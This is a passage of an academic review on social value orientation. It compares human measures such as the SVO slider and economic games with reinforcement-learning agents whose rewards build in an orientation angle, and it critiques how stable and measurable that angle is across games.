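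Such correlations are not low by the standards of personality research. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 3,523 effects from 770 studies of six economic games. The overall correlations between 51 personality traits and prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

Noise in the game choice lowers its observed correlation with the slider score. Thielmann and colleagues put the retest correlation of behaviour within a game at about 0.70 to 0.80. If the retest correlation is 0.70 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.915 for the slider, the highest observable correlation between them is 0.80, and Murphy and colleagues' 0.239 corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.30. Frei and colleagues' two-year figures give a lower ceiling, 0.46, and so a higher underlying correlation, 0.52. But 0.52 is probably an overestimate, because using two-year figures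 treats every real change of mind as noise. On either calculation, the slider score leaves much of a person's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma unexplained.

Whether a person cooperates depends partly on what she expects her partner to do. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) compared the expectations of prosocials with those of everyone else in 33 studies with 4,793 participants. Prosocials expected more cooperation in every study, and the median gap was 0.41 standard deviations. These expectations accounted for part of the link between orientation and cooperation. Individualists and competitors, too, were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to.

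A fixed weight on the other player's payoff does not explain that last result well. In many of the games, each player decides how much to give, and the experimenter multiplies the gift. The gift's cost to the giver and its benefit to the other player don't depend on what the other player does, so if θ is fixed, expectations should not affect giving. People who cooperate more when they expect cooperation must have some other motive, such as reciprocity, or be adjusting their stated expectations to justify what they have decided to do. Pletzer and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies found the same correlation whether experimenters asked for expectations before or after the choice.

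The role of expectations also limits how far the average of 0.30 applies to other payoffs. That average comes from social dilemmas, where defecting always brings a player more. In Chicken, the prosocials' optimism would favor defecting while their concern for the other player would favor cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, both would favor cooperating. The correlation could therefore be strong in one game and weak in the other even if no one's orientation changed.

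### When giving becomes cheaper

Economists can test more directly whether preferences hold when payoffs change, by varying the price of giving. Suppose a person has 60 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. In the first budget, a token is worth 1 point if she keeps it and 2 points if she gives it away, so she gives up half a point for each point the stranger gets. In the second budget the values are reversed, and she gives up 2 points for each point the stranger gets. The table shows four ways she might respond to the two budgets, with her points listed first and the stranger's second.

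| | Giving is cheap | Giving is dear |
|---|---|---|
| **Own-maximiser** | gives 0 tokens: 60/0 | gives 0 tokens: 120/0 |
| **Equaliser** | gives 20 tokens: 40/40 | gives 40 tokens: 40/40 |
| **Total-maximiser** | gives 60 tokens: 0/120 | gives 0 tokens: 120/0 |
| **Inconsistent chooser** | gives 10 tokens: 50/20 | gives 50 tokens: 20/50 |

When each point given to the other person takes more tokens, the equaliser gives more tokens and the total-maximiser gives fewer, but each follows a single preference throughout. The last person's two choices cannot both come from one preference that values both people's points. In the first budget she chose 50/20, although 20/50 would have used only 45 of her 60 tokens. In the second she chose 20/50, although 50/20 would have used only 45. Each time, she could have chosen her allocation from the other budget and used the leftover tokens to add points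 for both people.

This is a revealed-preference test. With more budgets, it also covers chains of choices. If a participant chooses A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, then to pass she must not choose C from a budget that would have bought A with tokens to spare. A set of choices passes exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them. Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the test to altruism in *Giving According to GARP* (the generalised axiom of revealed preference), and most of their participants passed.

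The result is good evidence that people's concern for others has a stable structure, but it doesn't show that a single angle can describe that structure. A person with a fixed θ gives away all her tokens or none. In the first budget she gives everything if θ exceeds 26.6°, and in the second if it exceeds 63.4°. The equaliser's choices pass the revealed-preference test but fit no single θ. Only one player makes a decision in the test, so it also doesn't show whether the same utility function would predict choices in games where expectations and reciprocity matter.

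### The same people in different games

Thielmann and colleagues estimate that a person's behaviour correlates at about 0.40 between one game and another, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 when the same game is repeated. But a correlation between choices can understate the stability of θ. Suppose that everyone has a fixed orientation and never makes a mistake, and that half of them are above the threshold for cooperating in one game while a fifth are above the threshold in another. Everyone who cooperates in the second game also cooperates in the first, but the two sets of choices correlate at only 0.5. The estimate of 0.40 is not far below what perfectly stable orientations would produce in this example.

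Games also differ in which motives players can act on. The sender in a Trust Game hands over money that the other player may keep, so trust matters there in a way it does not in a Dictator Game. Thielmann and colleagues call such features affordances, and for several traits the correlations varied between games as their analysis of affordances had predicted. The results of Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) only partly fitted their hypotheses, and they question whether every mixed-motive game makes people notice a conflict between self-interest and concern for others.

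Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested this more strictly in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. They had the same people play several games, estimated each person's inequality aversion from some of their choices, and checked the estimates against their other choices. The model predicted the group's choices reasonably well and individuals' choices less well. A group average can be right even if most individual predictions are wrong, because the errors cancel. Anyone who claims that an orientation transfers between games should therefore show that it does so for individual people or agents.

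Richer models help up to a point. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted people into three types. People of every type gave the other's payoff more weight when they were ahead than when they were behind. The types were stable over time, and estimating separate weights for each person improved predictions of new choices only slightly. A few types, each with two weights, may therefore describe people about as well as individual estimates do, which suggests that individual estimates contain a lot of noise.

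### Outside the laboratory

Some researchers doubt that these findings hold outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, found that people's choices in such games explained little of their social behaviour in the field. The usual reply is that a single choice is noisy and that averages over many choices predict better. Retest data from the slider support this reply. Over two years, none of its six items had a retest correlation above 0.57, but the score that combines them reached 0.64.

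Averaging has limits, however. Suppose that a slider score correlates at 0.23 with each of several game choices, and that the choices correlate at 0.40 with one another. The score's correlation with the average of six choices is then 0.33, and even with an unlimited number of choices it would be only 0.36. The remaining gap between 0.36 and a perfect correlation comes from whatever the games have in common that the slider doesn't measure, not from noise.

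The panel that Frei and colleagues followed also suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Its members reported how often they had done things like giving food or money to a homeless person, and these reports were slightly more stable over two and four years than the slider scores. Yet an analysis of the first two waves, which Frei and colleagues cite, found that the reports correlated only weakly with the slider scores. Two fairly reliable measures that hardly correlate are probably measuring different things. However, Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocials donate more, volunteer more and take more care of the environment. Orientation seems to have some connection with everyday behaviour, but the stability of slider scores doesn't establish how strong that connection is.

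### A Centipede Game with two endings

A recent experiment changed one payoff and kept the rest of the game the same. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recruited 326 people online and gave them the slider, then had them play the Centipede Game. Two players take turns to stop or pass, and whoever stops takes 75% of a pot that grows by 40 points at each step. If nobody stopped in six steps, the game ended with nothing for either player in the version given to 164 participants, and with an equal split in the version given to the other 162. A purely self-interested player who expects the same of her partner should stop at the first step in both versions.

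We can work out what a fixed weight implies from the payoffs, which Saponara and colleagues later reused with language models. In the table, each player expects her partner to stop at the next step. Player A's payoff is listed first, then player B's.

| Step | Player | Stops now | Passes, and partner stops | Passing is better if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30/10 | 20/60 | 11.3° |
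| 2 | B | 20/60 | 90/30 | 23.2° |
| 3 | A | 90/30 | 40/120 | 29.1° |
| 4 | B | 40/120 | 150/50 | 32.5° |
| 5 | A | 150/50 | 60/180 | 34.7° |

The threshold rises as the game goes on, so a fixed orientation can lead someone to pass early and stop later. In the version that ended with nothing, the share of players who stopped when their turn came did rise, by about 12 percentage points per step. In the version with the equal split, it stayed at around 20% after the first two steps. According to a statistical model fitted to the games, about 25% of games reached the equal split and fewer than 1% reached the ending with nothing.

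Games tended to end later when players had higher slider scores, with odds ratios of about 1.25 for player A's score and 1.33 for player B's (1 would mean no relationship). Games ended at step 2.92 on average when neither player was prosocial, 3.20 when one was, and 3.43 when both were. This difference of about half a step was smaller than the effect of the change of ending. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and everyone took the slider first, which may have made them think about sharing.

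Participants played the game twice, with different partners. In the version that ended with nothing, about half of them passed the same number of times in both games. In the version that ended with an equal split, only 38% did, and 42% passed more often the second time. These figures overstate how much people changed their minds, because when a player's partner stops first, we can't see how long the player would have gone on. In both versions, players who had been able to stop the first game themselves were much less likely to change.

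Saponara and colleagues also fitted an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population and all players share a single weight on the other player's payoff. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 for the version that ends with nothing and 0.4 for the version that ends with an equal split, equivalent to angles of 5.7° and 21.8°. They take the higher weight as a sign of how much social preferences matter when a fair outcome is possible. But the model has no separate term for a preference for equal shares, so the weight may reflect that preference as well as any difference in trust. Each participant also played only one version, so the weights can't show whether any one person's orientation changed with the payoffs.

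## How is an orientation built into a learning agent, and does its behaviour show it?

Nobody knows a person's true θ, so researchers can only check one imperfect measure of it against another. With a reinforcement learning agent, designers can write a chosen angle into the reward before training, then check whether the agent's learned behaviour reflects it.

### Where the orientation enters training

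Most of these agents learn in a Markov game, which moves from one state to the next instead of ending after a single choice. At each step, every agent receives an observation, such as the part of a map around it, and picks an action. The actions together determine each agent's reward and, usually with some randomness, the next state. The policy is typically a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of

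U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

where U₀, U₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A common way of doing this is the actor-critic method, in which a second output of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current observation. When an action leads to more than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. When it leads to less, training makes it less likely.

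For an ordinary agent, U is the reward r that it receives from the game. A built-in orientation replaces r with a quantity that also depends on what the other agents receive, and leaves the map, actions and rules unchanged. In the terms of interdependence theory, the game supplies the given payoffs and U supplies the effective ones, but the agent never sees a matrix of either. It learns by trial and error which behaviour raises U with the partners it happens to train with. Two agents with the same θ can therefore learn different policies. An agent can also fail to act on its θ because it never found, during training, the behaviour that would have raised U.

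### Two formulas for one angle

The approach goes back to McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the SVO angle as a target. If R is the list of rewards in the group, r the agent's own reward and r̄ the mean reward of all the others, the observed reward angle is

θ(R) = arctan(r̄ / r)

and the agent learns to maximise

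U = r − w · |θ_SVO − θ(R)|

where θ_SVO is the target and w sets how much a miss costs. Later work uses a weighted sum instead:

U = r · cos θ + r̄ · sin θ

This is Griesinger and Livingston's formula, but it uses the others' mean outcome instead of one other person's outcome. Madhushani and colleagues used it to train their agents for Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

The table shows single steps of a five-player game for an agent at 75°. A player gains 1 point for eating an apple. When a player fires a beam at another, the shooter loses 1 point and the victim loses 50, so the mean for the other four players is −12.5. The table uses w = 0.2 and angles in radians, the usual unit in computer code. One radian is about 57.3°, so the same w would make the penalty 57 times as large if the angles were in degrees.

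| What happens in the step | r | r̄ | θ(R) | U, target angle | U, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and two others eat | 1 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| The agent and all four others eat | 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Only the four others eat | 0 | 1 | 90° | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| The agent fires at another player | −1 | −12.5 | 85.4° | −1.04 | −12.33 |

In the first row, the observed angle is 48.4° (0.845 radians) below the target, so the penalty is 0.17 and U is 0.83. The weighted sum is 1 × 0.259 + 0.5 × 0.966, or 0.74. If the agent could move the group from the first row to the third by leaving its apple, it would do so under the weighted sum, because giving up 1 point to raise the others' mean by 0.5 is worthwhile at any angle above 63.4°. Under the target formula it would eat the apple, because the largest penalty a 75° agent can incur from non-negative rewards is 0.26,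 much less than the 1 point it gets from eating.

The target angle still matters over a whole episode. McKee and colleagues smooth the observed rewards over time, so the current angle also reflects recent apples, and the penalty can recur at every step while the agent eats apples only occasionally. An agent that eats one apple every five steps and incurs a penalty of 0.17 at each step loses 0.85 for every point it gains, so its behaviour depends on the penalty weight w as much as on the target angle.

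The same angle also describes different preferences in the two formulas. An agent with a 0° target has a slight reason to keep the others from eating, rather than being indifferent to them, because its U is 1 when it eats alone but only 0.91 when two of the other four eat as well. At 45°, the weighted sum ranks a reward of 1 for the agent and 3 for the others (2.83) above 1 each (1.41). The target formula reverses that order (0.91 and 1), which is closer to an equaliser's ranking. Even at 90°, the target formula counts the agent's own reward in full.

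Another problem is that a plain arctangent depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so it returns 45° both when everyone gains a point and when everyone loses one. It also gives −45° both to an agent that loses a point while the others gain one and to an agent that gains at the others' expense. In the last row of the table, shooting someone produces an angle of 85.4°, close to that of a pure altruist. A version of the function that uses both signs would give −94.6°. The flaw disappears when no reward is negative, and McKee and colleagues report that selfish agents, at least, soon learned not to fire at one another. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), a study of traffic-like encounters between people and machines, makes both rewards strictly positive by design. Its angle therefore always lies between 0° and 90° and cannot register a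 competitor.

### The apple games

McKee and colleagues trained agents in two five-player games, each lasting 1,000 steps. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and each apple regrows faster when more uneaten apples are around it. Once a patch is empty, it stays empty. A group can harvest indefinitely if everyone leaves the last apple of each patch, but whoever eats that apple gets the point at once. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning brings no reward, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. Both games include the beam.

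Each population had 30 agents, and McKee and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five from it for training. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every agent at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the agents' angles from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average total reward of a group at the end of training, and an equality score that is 0 when one agent gets everything and 1 when all agents get the same amount.

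| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
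| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

Higher angles clearly went with higher returns, but far from proportionally. In Cleanup, going from 0° to 45° hardly raised returns, and an observer who saw only how many apples each population collected couldn't have told the prosocial populations from the selfish ones. At a mean of 60°, the standard deviation between populations (335.0) was larger than the average return, so probably only some of those populations learned to keep the river clean.

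Groups made up entirely of altruists produced a lot but shared it unequally. McKee and colleagues explain this as a way of resolving a situation in which every agent prefers that the others get the apples. Most of the agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting the apples, against their own built-in preference. An observer would describe those few as selfish, although they had the same 90° target as the rest.

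Because totals can hide this kind of inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. They credit the diversity of orientations, which may be right, but the design makes it hard to tell because there were no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, where the mixed ones did best. The only mean orientation that both kinds of population share is 45°. At that mean, their returns were similar in HarvestPatch, given how much the mixed populations varied, and near zero in Cleanup. Perhaps 75° is a better target than 90°, with or without diversity.

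Some separate evidence suggests that mixing orientations makes agents behave more differently from one another. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) compares populations of four agents that learned HarvestPatch with no built-in orientation, identical orientations or diverse orientations. An index of how much the agents' choices of action varied within a population was 0.30, 0.30 and 0.37 respectively. Diverse orientations raised the index, but most of the variation was present without them. A difference in behaviour between two agents is therefore weak evidence of a difference in orientation.

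### Did the agents reach their targets?

Of the tests in the 2020 study, the closest to a measurement compares each agent's target angle with the reward angles it obtained. McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population per game, with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. For each extra degree of target, the reward angle rose by 1.51° in HarvestPatch and by 2.08° in Cleanup. In both games the reward angles were below the targets, so the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their built-in orientation implied.

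An observer who used the reward angle to measure orientation would therefore tend to rank these agents correctly but misestimate their target angles. For example, two agents with targets of 67.5° and 82.5°, one standard deviation either side of the mean, are 15° apart. On the fitted lines, their observed angles differ by about 23° in HarvestPatch and 31° in Cleanup.

The lines also can't hold over the whole range. Even if a 75° agent had hit its target exactly, a slope of 1.51 would bring the observed angle down to 0° at a target of about 25°, and a slope of 2.08 would do so at about 39°. The angle can't go below 0° unless somebody loses points, so the relationship must flatten somewhere. The data don't show where, because nearly all the targets are clustered around 75°.

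McKee and colleagues chose the weight w separately for each game by trying several values on uniform altruists and keeping the one with the highest total return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. The penalty for missing the target by a given angle was therefore twice as large in HarvestPatch as in Cleanup. An agent labelled 75° in one game had different preferences from an agent labelled 75° in the other, so comparing their behaviour would not test whether an orientation carries over between games. The value of w that maximises a group's return also need not be the one at which agents follow their targets most closely.

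A more basic weakness of the reward angle is that it measures what the agent and its partners received, not what the agent chose. An agent that stands still while the others eat apples gets 90°, and so does one that runs after every apple but always arrives too late.

McKee and colleagues also measured the agents' behaviour, which is less open to this objection. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevents a crowd from stripping a patch. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and were more likely to go to the river while apples were still in view. These effects are statistically clear but modest. The score for sparing last apples, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0065 per degree of target angle, or about 0.1 between the two agents at 67.5° and 82.5°. Using such behaviour as a measure requires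 knowing the game well enough to say which acts help others, and those acts differ from game to game.

### Can the people who play with them tell?

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) paired human players with agents that had different orientation angles θ. They played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. For an agent that follows the weighted sum, taking such a coin is worth cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is positive below 26.6° and negative above it.

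The agents had angles of 0° and 45°, one on each side of that threshold. (Madhushani and colleagues credit the weighted sum to this study, though the study describes θ as a target distribution of rewards.) The 0° agents quickly learned to collect coins of both colours. Their combined score stayed around zero, as expected if half the coins are the wrong colour, since a coin of the right colour adds 1 to the total and one of the wrong colour subtracts 1. The 45° agents learned more slowly, collected fewer coins, and left most of the other player's coins alone. Each kind also had a clumsy version that made half its moves at random.

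Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents for money. In the first, a point was worth 10 cents, and participants lost 20 cents whenever an agent took their coin. After each one-minute round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner had been. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the 0° agents, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. The gap in warmth remained in the other two studies, where every payoff was 2 points higher. One participant wrote of a 0° agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

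The ratings also predicted which agents participants wanted to play with. In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play another round with it or play alone. The warmer they had found the agent, the more likely they were to play with it again, and their ratings predicted this choice better than the points they had earned did. How competent they found it made no difference. In the first two studies, people preferred partners they thought less competent, perhaps partly because a less competent agent takes fewer of their coins.

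So a built-in orientation can be plain enough for a stranger to notice within a minute. But the experiment used only two angles, far apart, in a game where one kind of act distinguishes them. Under the weighted sum, agents at 30° and 60° should both leave the wrong coins alone, and there is no reason to think participants could tell them apart. A warmth rating is therefore evidence about which side of a threshold an agent is on, but it doesn't give the agent's angle.

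### Rewards with more than one parameter

The uniform altruists, with their few rich agents and many poor ones, suggest that an angle leaves out something that matters to a group. Several later designs add a concern for equality. Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, trained agents in a repeated Trust Game on

own + a · other − b · |own − other|

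with a and b at zero for "proself" agents and at random values up to 0.5 for "prosocial" ones. As in Charness and Rabin's model, the weights depend on who is ahead. With both parameters at 0.5, the agent acts like one at 63.4° when it is ahead and like one at 0° when it is behind.

Duggins and colleagues compared the agents with people who had played the same computer opponents and then said whether they cared about the opponent's score. Prosocial people transferred 15 percentage points more of their coins than proself people, on average. Between prosocial and proself agents, the gap was 8 points for one type of learning system and 3 for the other. On the last turn, when the player who returns money has nothing more to gain from generosity, prosocial agents and prosocial people were both less likely than their proself counterparts to keep nearly everything. But prosocial agents' overall pattern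 of transfers matched that of prosocial people no more closely than proself agents' did.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use

U = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and their chosen α of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 66.8°. Such an agent prefers 0 for itself and 4 for the other (worth 2.8) to 2 each (worth 2). Lowering ρ to 0.2, the value they chose for Cleanup, leaves the equal split at 2 but reduces the unequal one to 0.67. Because the formula fails for negative numbers, they apply it to gains and losses separately and subtract the second result from the first. This also keeps gains and losses apart, which the arctangent does not. They use sums of future rewards as inputs because in these games one agent often eats long after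 another has cleaned.

In a hard version of Cleanup with two agents, where the cleaning action failed half the time, both agents ended up cleaning in nine of ten training runs. With a reward that averaged the two agents' points, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run. Wei and colleagues then varied the parameters one at a time. Putting more weight on the other agent's reward increased the total amount of cleaning. Lowering ρ left that amount about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. A measure that returns one angle would have to merge these two effects, although they are easy to tell apart in the agents' behaviour.

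An average over all the others also hides which of them the agent cares about. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior of Networked Mixed-Motive Learning Agents* (2026) varies agents' preferences over others in a network and reports consistent shifts in how they gather resources in Harvest and Cleanup.

### Caring about rewards one cannot see

All these formulas need the other agents' rewards as inputs. These are easy to provide in a simulation, but a car made by one company has no access to the reward function of a car made by another. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, let each agent see during training what the others observe and do, but not what they receive. The agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses that prediction to estimate what it would have earned in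 the others' situations. These estimates replace the others' actual rewards in the formula.

Using estimated rewards in place of true ones worked well in two of three games. In Escape Room, some agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that others can leave by a door and earn 10. Purely selfish agents never learned to pull it. Agents that valued the others' average outcome reached the best possible result without seeing anyone's reward. In Cleanup, groups produced about as many apples with estimated rewards as with true ones, and the best of them divided the returns more evenly. In the third game, Commons Harvest, groups with access to the true rewards produced more, and Mohamed and colleagues think the estimates were worst there.

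In their SVO agents, the nominal angle can be far from the angle implied by the weights an agent actually applies, because the social term includes the agent's own outcome and is added to its ordinary reward. In one version of the method, the agent's own results have a weight of 1 + α cos φ and the others' results have a weight of α sin φ, where φ is the nominal angle and α is the strength of the social term. With φ = 45° and α = 1, the weights are 1.71 and 0.71, which imply an angle of 22.5°.

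In Escape Room with five agents, if two have already pulled the lever, a third pull lets the remaining two out. The third agent loses 1, and the mean reward of the other four rises by 5. Counting only that step, a nominal 45° agent should pull only if α is above about 0.35. Mohamed and colleagues similarly found that, in training, SVO agents with a weak social term reached only about half of the best possible result.

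The estimates are also wrong when agents have different reward functions. In one test in Cleanup, an apple was worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents. An agent that estimates the others' payoffs from its own reward function can't detect this difference, so it misjudges how much its help is worth to them, even though its θ is exactly what the designer set.

### What a known angle is good for

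A built-in angle is a setting of the training process, so its value is known exactly. On its own it is a weak predictor of what the agent will do, because behaviour also depends on the formula, the strength of the social term, the other agents and how well training went. But it gives researchers a correct value to check a measure against, which no human subject can provide. Researchers can train agents with the same formula at angles across the whole range, including negative ones, and have someone who doesn't know the angles apply the measure. Comparing the results with the built-in angles shows whether the measure recovers their order, their spacing or their actual values.

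If a measure doesn't recover the orientation an agent was trained to have, the fault may lie with the measure or with the training. Simple games can help identify which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues used, an agent that follows the weighted sum at 60° should always cooperate. If it defects, it hasn't learned to act on its orientation, and a low reading correctly describes its play. If it cooperates in every round and the measure still reads 10°, the measure is wrong. This check isn't possible for the 2020 agents, because nobody has worked out what a perfectly trained 75° agent would do in HarvestPatch.

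## Does a built-in orientation still show when the payoff structure changes?

Researchers can test whether a built-in angle still shows when the payoffs change in two ways, which test different things. They can train a new agent in each game, with the same angle in its reward every time, and compare the results. Or they can train a single agent, stop its learning, and then change the payoffs. Nearly all the evidence on SVO comes from the first method, although a claim like "this agent is prosocial" is about a single agent. Payoffs may also affect which orientations exist, if agents with different angles have to compete.

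### The same angle in four games

Madhushani and colleagues put their Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt into the same gridworld. Two players walk around a map picking up green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both score according to what they are carrying. A player with three green resources and one red counts as cooperating with probability 0.75, and each player's score is the expected payoff from the game's matrix, given both players' probabilities. Both players then start again with one resource of each colour, and they can interact many times in an episode.

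For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Each agent spent about half its episodes playing with copies of itself and half with the others. Four comparison agents had no built-in orientation, and in every game these four ended up carrying similar mixtures. The agents with built-in angles carried different mixtures, and those with higher angles behaved more cooperatively. (The paper has the ratio of red to green rising with the angle but calls this more altruistic, so it presumably means green to red.)

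In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent learned either to cooperate or to defect, whatever its partner did. A fixed weight predicts this, since two of the angles are below both thresholds and two are above both. In the Stag Hunt, all four angles imply the same reply to a known move, so any differences must depend on what the agents expect their partners to do. An agent should hunt the stag if the probability that its partner cooperates is above 0.68 at −15°, 0.5 at 0°, 0.18 at 60° and 0.11 at 75°. Early in training, when agents pick up resources more or less at random, their partners carry about as much green as red, which puts the probability of cooperation near 0.5. That is above the thresholds for the two prosocial agents but below the threshold for the competitive one, which probably explains why they came to behave differently.

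Leaving later interactions aside, a 60° agent in Chicken should cooperate nearly always, like the 75° agent. It should defect against a partner who is certain to cooperate, as a selfish agent does, but no partner in this gridworld is certain to cooperate, because everyone starts with one red resource. Defecting is better at 60° only if more than 97.5% of the partner's resources are green, which takes at least 40 green ones to one red. The −15° agent should cooperate only if less than 23% of its partner's resources are green. These predictions fit the population of mostly cooperative and mostly defecting agents that Madhushani and colleagues report.

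They found the same ordering in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game with incentives similar to those in Chicken. For this game they added an agent at 90°. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2/5 of a point to every player, and a blue one gives 3/4 of a point to everyone except the eater, if these fractions are each player's share. An orange one takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25. Agents with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and even some orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue. Under the weighted sum, an agent above 53.1° does better by eating blue than red, ignoring the time that eating takes. For an agent at −15°, eating an orange mushroom is worthwhile if it deprives the other four players of about 1.5 points in total.

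The same angles had effects in the same direction in four games. This is good evidence about the reward formula, but little evidence about whether any agent has a stable orientation. The 60° agents in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are separate neural networks, trained from scratch, that share only a number in the reward. The study also has no angles between 0° and 60°, where both thresholds of the Prisoner's Dilemma lie, so it can't show whether behaviour changes where the theory predicts.

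### Selfish agents with different partners

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a purely selfish agent to do well against them. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it tended to do the opposite of its partner, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected. A fixed θ of 0° implies each of these replies.

A selfish agent trained against the comparison agents learned to defect unconditionally in the Stag Hunt, because its partners there always defected. An observer who then paired it with a cooperator would infer an angle below −26.6° and call the agent spiteful, although it had the same selfish reward as the agent that learned to match its partner. An agent's response to a cooperator is evidence of its orientation only if it met cooperators in training.

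The researchers tested whether varied partners would help an agent deal with strangers. They paired each selfish agent with partners it had never met, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and several versions of tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move). In the table, an agent would score 1 if it had the best result of any agent in every test, and 0 if it had the worst in every test.

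| | Trained against agents with built-in angles | Trained against comparison agents | Comparison agents themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training against agents with built-in angles showed a clear advantage only in the Stag Hunt, and even that advantage, 0.020, is doubtful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Madhushani and colleagues trained four selfish agents, two of them against partners that included agents from earlier stages of training. All four defected against everyone, so they should have scored about the same. Their scores instead ranged from 0.702 to 0.783, a spread about four times the Stag Hunt advantage, and the researchers don't explain why.

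### Multiplying the payoffs, or adding to them

The games above differ in the order of their payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding ten to each, keeps the order but can still change an agent's preferences, depending on the reward formula. The table compares the weighted sum with the target-angle formula of McKee and colleagues, which penalises an agent for missing its target. The agent has an angle of 45° and is replying to a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the penalty weight w is 3.

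| Payoffs | Weighted sum: cooperate | Weighted sum: defect | Target angle: cooperate | Target angle: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3 | 2.64 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 42.43 | 35.36 | 30 | 47.64 |
| 10 added to all | 18.38 | 17.68 | 13 | 14.41 |

With the weighted sum, cooperation remains better in every row. Multiplying the payoffs multiplies the values of cooperating and defecting by the same factor, and adding 10 raises both by the same amount. With the target angle, both changes turn a cooperator into a defector.

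McKee and colleagues point out that the reward angle does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards grow tenfold, the penalty therefore stays the same and becomes ten times weaker relative to the agent's own reward. Multiplying the penalty's weight, w, by ten as well would restore the original preferences.

Adding a constant to every payoff distorts the measurement more, because it changes the angles. Defecting on a cooperator yields 5 for the agent and 0 for its partner, an angle of 0°. Adding 10 to both payoffs gives 15 and 10, an angle of 33.7°, which is much closer to the target. As the constant grows, every outcome approaches 45°. The slider's neutral point of 50 raises the same problem.

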